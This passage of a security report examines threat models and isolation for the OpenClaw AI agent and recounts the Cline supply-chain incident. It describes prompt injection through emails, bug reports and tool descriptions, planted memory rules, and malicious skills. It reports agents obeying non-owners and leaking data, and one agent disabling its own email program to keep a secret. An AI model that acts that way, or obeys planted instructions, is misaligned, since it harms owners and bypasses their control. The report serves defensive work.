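The four documents overlap most on how an attacker gets in and least on what to do afterwards.

| | OpenClaw | MITRE | Huang | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Parts of the program | Only as targets of attacks | Data and code, by layer | General kinds of data |
| Entry points | Messages, web content, skills, gateway | Web content, links, skills, gateway | Messages, files, plug-ins, gateway | Prompts, emails, outside tools, other agents |
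| Trust boundaries | Five, on a diagram | Not mapped | Seven layers instead | General advice on separation |
| Attackers | One unnamed attacker | One unnamed adversary | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders and insiders |
| Failure without an attacker | No | No | Some accidental leaks between users | Yes, in detail |
| Persistent state | Skills and configuration | Memory and configuration | Memory, skills and session logs | Memory, briefly |
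| Connected accounts | Theft of credentials | Theft of credentials | Theft of credentials and browser sessions | Limits on access |
| Other people affected | Recipients of offensive messages | No | Users whose messages leak | Customers, in one example |
| Recovery | Rollback of skill updates | No | Protection of logs | Rollback and a line on incident response |

OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* covers malicious skills, poisoned skill updates and altered configuration, but it has no entry for altered memory, so the false reimbursement rule in *MemHarmBench* would not fit any of the three. OpenClaw's contributors also rate tampering with the configuration as only a medium risk because it "requires local access", but an agent on the host already has that access. The rating also does not account for the route described in OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an advisory in a public database of software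 flaws, in which a manipulated model could make lasting changes to protected settings, including the sandbox policy and gateway authentication. The model needed access to a tool reserved for the owner, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.20.

All three entries under *Impact (AML.TA0011)* in OpenClaw's threat model assume an attacker who runs commands, uses up the owner's credit or makes the agent send offensive messages, so they don't cover the deleted inbox or the gym's waiting list. The entry on offensive messages lists the harm as damage to reputation and omits the harm to recipients.

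The diagram of trust boundaries may also mislead readers about the sandbox. OpenClaw runs commands on the host by default, without asking, but the diagram shows tools running in a Docker sandbox by default. Docker is only the default type of sandbox once an owner turns sandboxing on. A firm that copied the diagram into its own threat model would list a protection it did not have.

None of the documents traces a connected account to the other accounts it gives access to. Tracing these accounts raised the office manager's count from six systems to 23. No general document could do this, because the results depend on whose mailbox it is and what colleagues have left on the shared drive.

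Recovery is the weakest area. The agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures "to detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", but do not specify what those procedures should include. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for ways to interrupt or halt an agent, which would have helped Yue in February.

### The assumption of one trusted operator

OpenClaw's developers assume that each gateway serves either one person or a team whose members trust one another. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its authority to use them, and an agent outside the sandbox can by default read the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The developers do not count either of these behaviors, or the default that lets commands run without approval, as a vulnerability.

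For a home user, this is mostly reasonable. If one person owns the machine and the agent takes messages only from that person, the agent has no other users' access to keep separate, and with an approval prompt before every command, the owner would mostly be confirming their own requests. The maintainers also need some rule for sorting reports, since they cannot patch prompt injection out of a language model. They close reports that show prompt injection without a further flaw, such as a way past the sandbox.

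Despite that rule, direct prompt injection is one of the three top priorities in the project's threat model. The two positions are compatible, because the threat model ranks risks while the rule defines what counts as a bug. But an owner who looks only for unfixed bugs will miss one of the project's top-priority risks. The scope has also narrowed. The 4 February version of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) said that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The current version refers readers to a separate policy, which excludes reports about gateways open to the internet and about operators who share a host without trusting one another.

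The assumption fits an office much less well. Suppose the firm of 40 adds the office manager's agent to its chat workspace so that everyone can ask it for documents. The staff trust one another not to steal, but a new sales assistant isn't allowed to read the salary letters that the manager can. The sales assistant can now ask the agent for anything the manager can open. A second agent for the sales team on the same gateway would not help unless the firm also changed the default access to sessions. Giving the sales team its own gateway, ideally on its own machine, would be safer. "Mutually trusting" is too loose a test for an office, so the firm should ask whether everyone who can message the agent is already allowed to see and do everything that the agent can.

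In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when people other than the owner can talk to an agent. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four with the open model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6, and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. One agent was asked to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its email program. *ClawSafety* (2026) attributes such failures to the lack of a reliable way to tell an owner's instructions from anyone else's.

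The study looked for examples of failure and did not measure rates. Its agents had unrestricted command shells, in some cases with administrator rights. The study also describes several attacks that failed. OpenClaw's developers could fairly reply that they do not support hostile users sharing an agent. An office should not adopt the project's threat model unchanged, because the model excludes that situation.

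Outsiders can pose a threat even when an agent has only one operator. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) considers a solo developer who uses OpenClaw to answer customer email for a booking service. The agent has to read messages from any customer, so a list of permitted senders would not keep out a malicious customer.

### What users and developers report

Reports from people who use OpenClaw offer a partial check on these lists. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and manual review cut these to 162. The study also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security problems in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Together, the reports contained 521 instances of 59 types of software weakness, which the study sorted into eight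 groups. The last column of the table below is only a rough match.

| Group | Instances | Nearest threats in OpenClaw's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | Stolen tokens, faked senders, intercepted pairing codes |
| Exposure of data | 96 | Extraction of session data, data sent to outside addresses |
| Injection | 87 | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | Malicious skills and skill updates |
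| Secrets | 35 | Stolen tokens, credentials taken by skills |
| Network | 22 | Discovery of open gateways |
| Resources | 18 | An attacker who uses up the owner's credit |
| Monitoring | 18 | None |

Most of the groups have a counterpart in the draft, but the emphasis differs. OpenClaw's contributors rate faked senders and intercepted pairing codes as unlikely, whereas access control is the largest group in the reports. The draft and the reports differ partly because this group includes open gateways and permissive defaults, which the developers treat as out of scope or intentional. The draft also omits some causes of the harms it covers. One user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and processed about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, in six hours. The draft covers this kind of loss only when an attacker causes it.

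The counts are a poor measure of how often each problem occurs. Reddit posts contributed two weaknesses each on average and GitHub issues about one, so a long complaint counts for more than a short one. One post reported an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, plain-text credentials and missing logs. Some posts are warnings rather than accounts of experience. One, which gave the paper its title, describes what a malicious email "could" do, and another repeats a count of exposed gateways. Some posters may also have read a published threat list, so agreement between the posts and the lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhond and colleagues treat their material as reports of concern, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and do not claim that it is representative.

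A sample like this can show that people are worried about a threat, and it can reveal something that a list left out, such as the overnight loop. It can't show that a threat is rare, partly because companies may keep their incidents private. Victims of altered memory may also never notice it, since *MemHarmBench* found that agents followed planted rules while completing their normal work. The classification has no group for altered memory. It was designed for software weaknesses, so it also has no obvious place for an agent that uses a legitimate permission in a way its owner did not want.

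Akhond and colleagues also searched the Reddit comments for ways to reduce the risk and collected 543 suggestions. Narrower access made up 27% of them and isolation 17%, followed by monitoring, care with skills, credential management, human approval and network limits. None of the seven groups is about recovery.

### Do long lists help anyone set priorities?

A small firm can't act on 39 threats or 100 recommended practices at once. Van hamme and colleagues argue that existing catalogues mainly describe classes of problem and don't give organisations a way to decide which ones matter in their own setup. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, most research examines single attack routes or components rather than the agent's whole life cycle.

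The ratings in the lists are not much help either. Huang rates 23 of his 39 threats critical or high. He rates poisoning of the skill registry only medium, although Koi had counted 824 malicious skills there four days earlier. In OpenClaw's draft, two threats with medium likelihood and critical impact have different overall risk levels, and so do two with high likelihood and medium impact. All 13 sets of ratings are the same as in February, even though ClawHub has since added scanning and the contributors have lowered the remaining risk of malicious skills from critical to high.

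In MATRA, the method Van hamme and colleagues propose, the owner first decides how bad it would be if someone read, changed or blocked access to each asset. For the worst outcomes, the owner then works backwards to the steps needed to cause them and the routes to each step. A step is as likely as its easiest route, and the outcome is as likely as its least likely step, because every step has to succeed. The risk is the outcome's likelihood multiplied by its impact.

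In the booking service example, a malicious customer who wants other customers' records has to manipulate the agent and then get the data out. Both steps are highly likely to succeed in a default installation, and the impact is high, so the risk has the maximum score of 9. Running commands in a container with no network access blocks one route for the data, but the score stays at 9 because the agent's email and chat tools work outside the container. It falls to 3 only when the owner also restricts who the agent can email and filters its replies. Together, these measures make the data hard to get out, though the agent is still as easy to manipulate.

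The same method works for accidents, except that the owner estimates how likely a mistake is instead of how capable an intruder would have to be. For example, a routine request could lead the agent to write a faulty database command that corrupts customers' bookings and triggers refunds. Van hamme and colleagues score this at 6, and a read-only database login reduces the score to 3.

These scores rest on expert judgement, and the team tested the method on only one imagined deployment. The method may also underestimate the danger when there are several moderately likely routes. Comparing the scores before and after a change is still useful to the owner. In this example, the container was a sensible precaution, but it did not reduce the risk the owner cared about most.

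Long lists are still useful in this method. Van hamme and colleagues first choose the outcomes to prevent, then check the MITRE and OWASP catalogues for routes they might have missed. The complaint about priorities is fair when a firm is given a list as a plan. The office manager's firm could start with the two or three outcomes it most needs to prevent, such as losing its customer database, and look up only the threats that could cause them.

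### What a usable threat model needs

A household or small firm can probably fit its threat model on two pages. It should cover the following:

- Assets, with the further accounts that each one opens. One Vercel employee's broad grant of access led an intruder to the settings of Vercel's customers.
- Entry points, including those that seem to be local. The one-click attack reached gateways that accepted only local connections.
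- Trust boundaries, with the check at each one and what that check relies on. OpenClaw's lists of permitted senders relied on usernames that a stranger could adopt.
- Possible attackers, described by the access they already have. Varonis obtained working passwords from its test agent with an outside email address and a plausible story.
- What the agent could do by mistake with each permission. Yue wanted suggestions, but her agent also had permission to delete.
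- Persistent state, both on the host and elsewhere. In *MemHarmBench*, false rules outlasted the notes they came from, and an OAuth consent would outlast a reinstallation of the host.
- Other people who could be harmed. The person at the front of the gym's waiting list had never agreed to deal with an agent.
- Controls, with a note of who or what can switch each one off. A single stolen gateway token could disable both OpenClaw's approval prompts and its sandbox.
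- How to stop the agent and recover, including who can do it, from where, which credentials to revoke and which clean copy to restore. Yue had to run to her Mac mini.
- A review date, and the changes that should bring it forward. Yue's trouble began when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

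## Isolating the machine, the accounts and the network

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers set out minimum conditions for companies that wanted to try OpenClaw. The agent should run on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work. It should use accounts, tokens and data created only for it, and none of the data should be sensitive. The company should review the agent's saved instructions, replace its credentials regularly and be ready to rebuild the whole environment. Microsoft tells companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", so all the conditions are designed for an agent that someone may take over.

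Companies normally reinstall a computer after something has gone wrong, but Microsoft advises doing it regularly, because a planted rule or schedule may cause no obvious symptoms. A rebuild removes such changes only if the backup doesn't contain them. Restoring a copy of OpenClaw's full directory would also restore tokens that a thief may already have. Owners can avoid this by backing up only the workspace, without the credentials, but the workspace includes the agent's memory files, so even this backup can bring back false information.

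Microsoft also suggests that most organisations may be right not to deploy OpenClaw. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells competing agents and recommends its own products for each control, but a company can meet all the conditions without buying those products.

### The advice from Singapore and China

On 10 March, China's computer network emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default settings, according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published six dos and six don'ts, which included strict limits on internet exposure, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). CNCERT's fuller guidelines of 22 March tell individuals to keep OpenClaw off everyday work computers and to run it without administrator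 rights or sensitive personal data, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). At the end of the month, China's cybersecurity standards body issued a draft guide that also covers removing an agent and finding "shadow agents" that employees have installed without approval. The draft excludes commercial products, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026).

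In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the most detailed advice, its *Case Study* (2026), which draws on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Two weeks later, the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which divides the recommendations between individuals and organisations.

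| | Microsoft | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Dedicated virtual machine or separate device | Dedicated device or separate cloud instance | Dedicated device, virtual machine or container |
| Accounts | Dedicated, with few permissions | Dedicated, with credentials kept out of the agent's view | No administrator rights |
| Data | Non-sensitive only | Keep sensitive data out of reach | No sensitive personal data |
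| Network | Outgoing connections only to known destinations | Outgoing connections through a proxy that enforces rules | Strict limits on exposure to the internet |
| Rebuilding | Regularly, and after any anomaly | After a compromise or anomaly | Removal covered in a draft guide |

The three sets of advice agree on most points, and the main difference is that China accepts a container. Singapore's CSA asks more of organisations than of households. It tells individuals to use an account with few privileges and to replace credentials regularly, but it gives only organisations the advice on proxies and on keeping credentials away from the agent.

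IMDA advises owners not to leave an agent unsupervised for long, especially if it can run commands or access accounts. This is hard to reconcile with an always-on agent, but an owner who wants a nightly job could follow the spirit of the advice by giving that job very few permissions.

Neither Microsoft nor IMDA measures how much any of these steps reduces the risk. Their advice is based on known incidents and ordinary security practice, so an owner has to judge each step by how it works.

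### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to one program. When the program tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system refuses unless the rules allow it. An agent confined to one folder can't read the tax returns in another. But the program still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape. The program can also misuse any access the rules allow. If the sandbox covers only the agent's tool calls, the gateway and its credentials remain outside it, which is how an attacker with a stolen gateway token could switch off OpenClaw's sandbox.

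A container gives a program its own view of the files, the running processes and the network. A command to delete everything, run inside the container, would delete only the container's files and any folders the owner has shared with it. The container shares the host's kernel, so it has the same weakness as a process sandbox. Owners also weaken this isolation, for example by sharing their home folder or leaving outgoing connections unrestricted.

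A virtual machine is a simulated computer that has its own kernel and runs on a real computer, the host, under a program called a hypervisor. An intruder inside the virtual machine would need a flaw in the hypervisor to break out, and a hypervisor exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. Sharing folders or a clipboard with the host weakens the separation. By default, the virtual machine can usually reach the same printers, file servers and websites as the host.

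Anderson (2026) argues in *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked* that a container is not enough for an agent designed to interact with the system around it, and recommends a virtual machine or separate hardware. IMDA also warns that basic containerisation may be insufficient, because containers share the host's kernel. It gives both Docker and virtual machines as examples of basic containerisation, but virtual machines do not share the host's kernel. CNCERT's guidelines accept containers with proper isolation.

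Sceptics are right to distrust a container on a laptop full of personal files, because one escape would expose everything. On a machine that holds nothing else, an escape gives an intruder much less. An intruder may also not need to escape. Eykholt and colleagues tested two commercial agents whose containers already held sensitive material. A virtual machine is still the better default, since it is only slightly harder to set up, but an owner should first check what is inside the container and where it can connect.

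### Agent containment in Windows

Microsoft has begun to build these layers into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. A developer or administrator writes a policy listing the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces it. *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* (Claessens, 2026) reported a stable release in October, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) confirms that the release is for Windows 11.

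| Feature | What it does | Release status |
|---|---|---|
| MXC | Enforces a policy on files and network destinations | General release in October |
| Process isolation | Confines generated code within the user's own session | Announced in June for early preview |
| Session isolation | Gives the agent a separate user account, desktop and clipboard | Announced in June for early preview, without an interactive desktop |
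| Micro-virtual machines | Give the agent a small virtual machine of its own | On the roadmap in June |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Runs the agent on a disposable cloud PC | Generally available by June |
| Agent identity and central management | Distinguish the agent's activity from a person's and let administrators manage local containers | Promised "soon" in October |

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent can edit the site's code but only read the production server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration because that would be quicker, Windows blocks the change, whatever the model or a plug-in outputs. Keeping the policy outside the agent's control corrects the weakness in OpenClaw's own sandbox. The agent could still break the website by writing bad code.

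The strength of the separation depends on the container the developer chooses. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding setup in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. Microsoft considers micro-virtual machines a better fit for sensitive data or untrusted outside code, and an always-on agent that reads email and installs skills would usually handle both. The company says language models are developing ways to escape sandboxes, but it gives no figures.

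Linux containers are also now generally available on Windows through its Linux subsystem. According to *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026), administrators can disable them or restrict them to approved sources. This release is separate from MXC, which had Linux container support on its roadmap in June.

OpenClaw can already use MXC on Windows, and NVIDIA offers a version called NemoClaw, which combines a sandbox with network rules and a choice of models, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Easiest Way to Run an Always-On OpenClaw Assistant*. These packages spare owners some difficult configuration, but CSA tells organisations to verify for themselves that such variants meet their security needs. Microsoft's June announcement does not mention its February advice against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, so owners should not assume that MXC has made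 it obsolete.

### Separate hardware, networks and management access

A separate computer keeps the agent away from its owner's documents and browser sessions. Because the two machines don't share a kernel, an intruder can't use a kernel exploit on one to take over the other. The owner can also unplug the agent's computer without losing their own work. But a second Mac mini would not have saved Summer Yue's emails, because a mail token gives the same access from any computer.

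The agent's machine can also contact other devices on its network. Putting it on a separate segment, which a router or firewall keeps apart from the rest of the network, stops an intruder on the machine from trying the door-entry system or a laptop in the next room. The guest Wi-Fi on many home routers is one such segment. The intruder can still reach online accounts, because the segment has an internet connection. The separation can also block useful tasks. Danny John Kurian's agent turns on his PC remotely, and it would probably need an exception to do that from a guest network. Each exception should allow only one kind of connection to one device.

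Private management access keeps outsiders away from the agent's controls. In *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, Jim Gumbley, information security officer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, advises owners to let the gateway accept connections only from its own machine. To manage it from elsewhere, they should use a virtual private network (VPN) or an encrypted tunnel, which admits only people with the right key. This would have hidden the thousands of control pages that scanners found in early 2026. It does not filter the emails, web pages and chat messages that the agent reads, and the one-click attack worked through the browser of an owner who already had access.

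### Egress control

Most of the layers so far restrict what an intruder can reach from the agent's host. Egress control also makes it harder to send stolen data out or download more malware. The simplest version is a firewall that allows outbound connections only to listed destinations. If the list contains only the mail service, the chat service and the model provider, a malicious skill can't send a password file directly to its author's server.

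IMDA prefers a proxy, a separate program that all the agent's outgoing requests must pass through. A proxy can limit the number of requests, inspect their contents and keep a record, whereas a basic firewall can check little more than their destination. To inspect encrypted requests, the proxy has to decrypt them. This gives it access to the firm's mail, so the machine it runs on becomes sensitive too.

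An agent can still send data out through any permitted destination. If it may send email, it can send a customer list to a stranger, and the firewall will register only a normal connection to the mail service. Allowing a file-sharing website may also allow uploads to someone else's account there. Unless the model runs locally, its provider is on nearly every list of permitted destinations, and IMDA notes that messages, files and emails may go to that provider automatically as the agent works.

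Gumbley calls egress control "the most underrated control for agent safety" but accepts that a list strict enough to stop every leak would also stop the agent from doing anything useful. Narrower rules help, so an owner should limit recipients and actions as well as addresses, as in the booking-service example by Van hamme and colleagues.

IMDA also warns that a network rule may be in place but have no effect because of another setting on the machine. It recommends negative tests, in which the owner asks the agent to do something forbidden and checks that it fails. An owner could ask it to open an unapproved website or read a file outside its folder. If the agent declines to try, the test doesn't show whether the firewall works, so the owner should also try the connection directly from the agent's machine.

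### The agent's own accounts and credentials

A dedicated identity is an account that belongs to the agent and has its own permissions. If the agent has its own mailbox, an attacker who takes over the agent can't search the owner's mail or use the owner's mailbox to reset passwords. The owner can check the mail service's log to see which messages the agent sent, and can close the agent's account without losing their own. The agent can still misuse anything people share with it, such as a payroll file that the office manager forwards to its address.

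Anderson recommends forwarding only selected, non-sensitive messages to the agent's mailbox. The agent keeps its own calendar, which the owner can view alongside their own. He also suggests a separate account with the model provider and a hard spending limit, which would have helped the user whose agent ran in a loop all night.

Even a dedicated credential can leak, so IMDA advises organisations not to show it to the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the password or token should be. A proxy on another machine checks the request, takes the real credential from a secure store and inserts it before forwarding the request. An infostealer on the agent's host would find only the placeholder. Gondolin, a tool that Thoughtworks mentions, does this for agents in small virtual machines.

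An intruder who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, which adds the real credential to any request its rules allow. The proxy limits credential theft much more than misuse. But once the owner disconnects the agent, the intruder has no token to use elsewhere.

Short-lived tokens give some of the same protection. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, one that the owner replaces every 30 days will work for another 15 days on average, while one that expires after an hour will work for another 30 minutes. These averages hold only if the thief does not also get the refresh token.

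### Applying the layers to the office assistant

The office manager's agent had six connections that gave it access to 23 systems in all. The table adds one layer of isolation at a time and shows how many systems remain open to an intruder who controls both the agent and its machine, assuming that the mailbox, calendar, chat, code repository and shared drive are online services.

| Layer added | Systems removed | Systems left |
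|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, container or virtual machine | None | 23 |
| Clean separate computer with no saved keys | None | 23 |
| Separate network segment | Accounting server, backup store, door-entry system | 20 |
| Private management access | None | 20 |
| Egress control | None | 20 |
| The agent's own mailbox and calendar | Five outside accounts | 15 |
| A chat account limited to one channel | Two shared logins | 13 |
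| Access to one folder of the shared drive | Four supplier portals | 9 |
| No access to the code repository | Repository, build service, customer database, cloud account | 5 |
| Credentials inserted by a proxy | None | 5 |

Changes to the agent's accounts remove 15 of the 18 systems from its reach, and the network segment removes the other three. The new mailbox removes only five of the eight outside accounts because the spreadsheet on the shared drive still gives access to the other three. Adding the clean computer doesn't lower the count at first, because the repository also gives access to the cloud account. But without the clean computer, the saved key would keep the cloud account open and the final count would be six.

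Egress control removes nothing from the count because the intruder could email the supplier passwords out and log in from another computer. It would still slow down a bulk theft and block much ordinary malware. The count also excludes the benefits of private management access, which makes a takeover less likely, and the proxy, which shortens a takeover. A firm that looked only at the last column might wrongly skip both.

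The five remaining systems are the agent's machine, its mailbox, its calendar, one chat channel and one folder. An intruder could still write to staff from the agent's address, but no longer in the manager's name.

### A home layout and an office layout

At home, the owner could put a Mac mini on the router's guest network and leave their laptop, phone and backup drive on the main one. The agent runs on the Mac mini under an ordinary user account, in a virtual machine if the owner can manage one. It has its own email address and calendar, and an account with the model provider that has a spending cap. The gateway accepts only local connections, and the owner sends requests through a messaging app. For maintenance, they use the Mac mini directly or connect through a VPN.

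Many home routers can't restrict outgoing connections by destination. The owner can instead use a firewall on the Mac mini that the agent's account can't change, but an intruder who gained administrator rights could switch it off. Because control over outgoing connections is weak in this layout, keeping private data off the machine matters more. The owner should also check from the Mac mini that the backup drive is out of reach, because guest networks differ in what they block.

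The firm of 40 needs three network segments: one for staff computers, one for the accounting server, backups and door-entry system, and one for the agent. A firewall blocks connections from the agent's segment to the other two. Within its own segment, the agent runs in a virtual machine that can contact only a proxy on a second computer. The proxy holds the real credentials and can connect to the mail, chat and file services and the model provider. It sends its records to a log store that the agent can't edit.

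One administrator manages both machines over a VPN, using a login the firm never stores on the agent's host. This follows IMDA's advice that stop controls, outgoing network rules and logging should be outside the agent's reach. The proxy now holds everything a thief would want, so the firm has to update it promptly and run nothing else on it. If nobody at the firm can do that, a simple firewall list and very narrow accounts would be safer than a neglected proxy.

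### Whether an isolated agent is still useful

Anderson says an owner can get "80% of the value with 0% of the risk" to critical systems, but does not explain where the figures come from. His examples are summarising public documents, writing code for a person to review and preparing for meetings from public profiles. An agent with no real accounts can do all of these well.

Thoughtworks takes the opposite view, that the most interesting uses need real data and permissions. Gumbley argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off, because a sandbox only marks the limit of what the owner is willing to lose. He uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with outsiders, all of which a normal mailbox provides.

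Gumbley is closer to the truth about personal assistants. An agent with its own empty calendar can't move the owner's meeting with Dana, and the office manager's agent can no longer tell her what arrived overnight unless she has forwarded it. Her firm gave up much of the agent's usefulness to get from 23 systems to five.

An owner can recover some of that usefulness by removing only one part of the trifecta. One agent could have read-only access to the real mailbox and permission to send summaries only to its owner. A malicious email might distort the summary, but the agent would not have permission to forward mail to a stranger. A second agent could browse the web without access to private data. IMDA recommends several narrow agents over a single powerful one. With OpenClaw, each agent needs its own gateway.

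### Whether a provider's computer reduces the risk

Renting a server protects the owner's laptop and home network, but the owner still has to configure and update the agent. According to Jiang, major Chinese cloud platforms were all offering one-click installation of OpenClaw by March, while CNCERT was warning about its default settings. CGTN (2026) reports that CNCERT, in its guidelines, asks cloud providers to assess and harden their hosts, add security protections and check their supply chains. These measures can make the server safer, but they don't reduce the access that the customer's mail token gives the agent.

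With a fully managed agent, the provider does more of the work. Microsoft says that if someone compromises an agent on Windows 365 for Agents, the impact "is contained to a disposable cloud instance". That is true of damage to the computer. But if the agent can write to a company's mailbox, which is outside the instance, deleting the instance will not recall the messages it sent or restore the ones it deleted.

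Providers also hold many customers' credentials in one place, which made the break-in at Context.ai so serious. A household with one well-maintained Mac mini avoids that risk, but few households have a security team or anyone watching the logs at night.

A managed service is therefore likely to be safer for people who would otherwise run an outdated agent on their everyday laptop. A firm that can maintain the office layout gains less from one and has to trust another company with its tokens. The office manager's firm would need to move the supplier passwords out of that spreadsheet in either case.

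## Responding to a compromised agent: the Cline incident and the published frameworks

Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach, but someone still has to notice and end the compromise. In February 2026, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations, had to do this publicly. They fixed the weakness within half an hour of its disclosure but missed one stolen credential. Eight days later, someone used that credential to install OpenClaw on other people's machines.

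### From an unanswered report to an unwanted release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Instructions hidden in a report could therefore lead the agent to run an outsider's code, which could spread to the release process and copy the credentials for publishing new versions.

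The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three more attempts to reach Cline, including a direct message to its chief executive. Khan received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

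By then, someone else probably had them. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub records to trace an attack on 28 January to an account that Khan says is not his. Khan had tested the weakness on a copy of the project and left that copy public, and the attacker had apparently found it. Even so, Cline had 27 days to switch the agent off between the first report and that attack.

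On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he forwarded it to the company. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and had found no unauthorised releases. Checking the releases was worthwhile, but it could show only that nobody had used a stolen token yet, not that the tokens had stopped working.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a registry developers install software from. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Someone had published it by hand from a user account, and it lacked the usual cryptographic record of where it was built. Cline published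 a clean version at 11:23 am, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that Cline marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30.

Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. At that rate, the attacker did not need to promote the release. Some downloads go to automated build systems, so neither figure is a count of people.

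### Why the dashboard misled the team

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the team deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. It then checked the organisation's npm token management page, which showed no active tokens. But that page did not list the exposed token even while it was active, so the check could not show whether the token had been revoked. Plate traces the release to a long-lived token on a separate npm account, which may be why the organisation's page did not list it.

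The team would have caught the mistake if it had used the old token for a harmless request and checked whether npm refused it. Cline now requires either this kind of test or a comparison of token fingerprints (short identifiers derived from the tokens) to confirm that the team revoked the token it meant to.

OpenClaw users could have made a similar mistake. GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026), an April advisory, describes a flaw that could let a running gateway keep accepting a replaced token until the gateway restarted. A user who checked only the settings would have seen the new token and assumed the old one no longer worked.

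Cline also permanently removed the bug-sorting agent and says that any similar automation in future will have read-only access and no shell. It separated its release process from files that other automated jobs could alter. It now publishes on npm only with short-lived credentials issued for each release, so there is no standing token to steal. Likhith and Plate both found that Cline's genuine releases already used such credentials before the incident. Plate concludes that Cline had also left the older method enabled, so it probably no longer needed the stolen token.

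The company is still working on formal deadlines for answering security reports. These may be the most valuable change, because a prompt reply in January would probably have prevented the theft of the token that the team overlooked.

### Was the installation harmless?

Cline describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and says that its installation, though unauthorised, "does not pose a security risk". The company compared the release with the previous version file by file and found no change apart from the added installation step. It also says that nobody accessed user data.

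Likhith calls OpenClaw "an exceptionally high-value implant" because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running after the user has removed Cline. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, is closer to Cline's view. He points out that the release did not start OpenClaw's gateway, compares the incident to a prank and sees no need to replace credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also describes the actual harm as limited but advises users to replace any credentials that were accessible on an affected machine. Snyk discloses a partnership with Cline. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as containing malicious code but describes OpenClaw as non-malicious.

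Plate has the better technical argument. Likhith assumes a running gateway and cites the one-click flaw, but the OpenClaw maintainers had fixed that flaw in January, and the Cline release installed the latest version. A copy of OpenClaw that has never been started and has no connected accounts can do very little.

Calling the incident harmless understates the risk, because updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw and users had to find and uninstall it themselves. An intruder who arrived later could have used it to run commands that security software might mistake for the developer's own. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

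Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, but he rejects the official low severity rating and puts the incident at the top of the scale. That is the right rating for Cline, because whoever held the token could have published something much worse, and a company that has lost control of its releases has a serious problem even if the intruder does something trivial with them. Plate's advice to users not to replace credentials was sound once people had compared the files, but a developer who found an unexplained agent at nine that morning had no such comparison and should have treated the machine as compromised.

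### Noticing a compromise

A compromised agent may do nothing that looks wrong. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team whose agent checks supplier invoices with an approved third-party tool. Someone changes the tool's description, which the agent reads as guidance, and the agent begins sending a summary of unpaid invoices along with its routine requests. The analyst using the agent still gets an ordinary answer. The agent has permission to read invoices and to contact the tool, so no single step is likely to set off an alarm.

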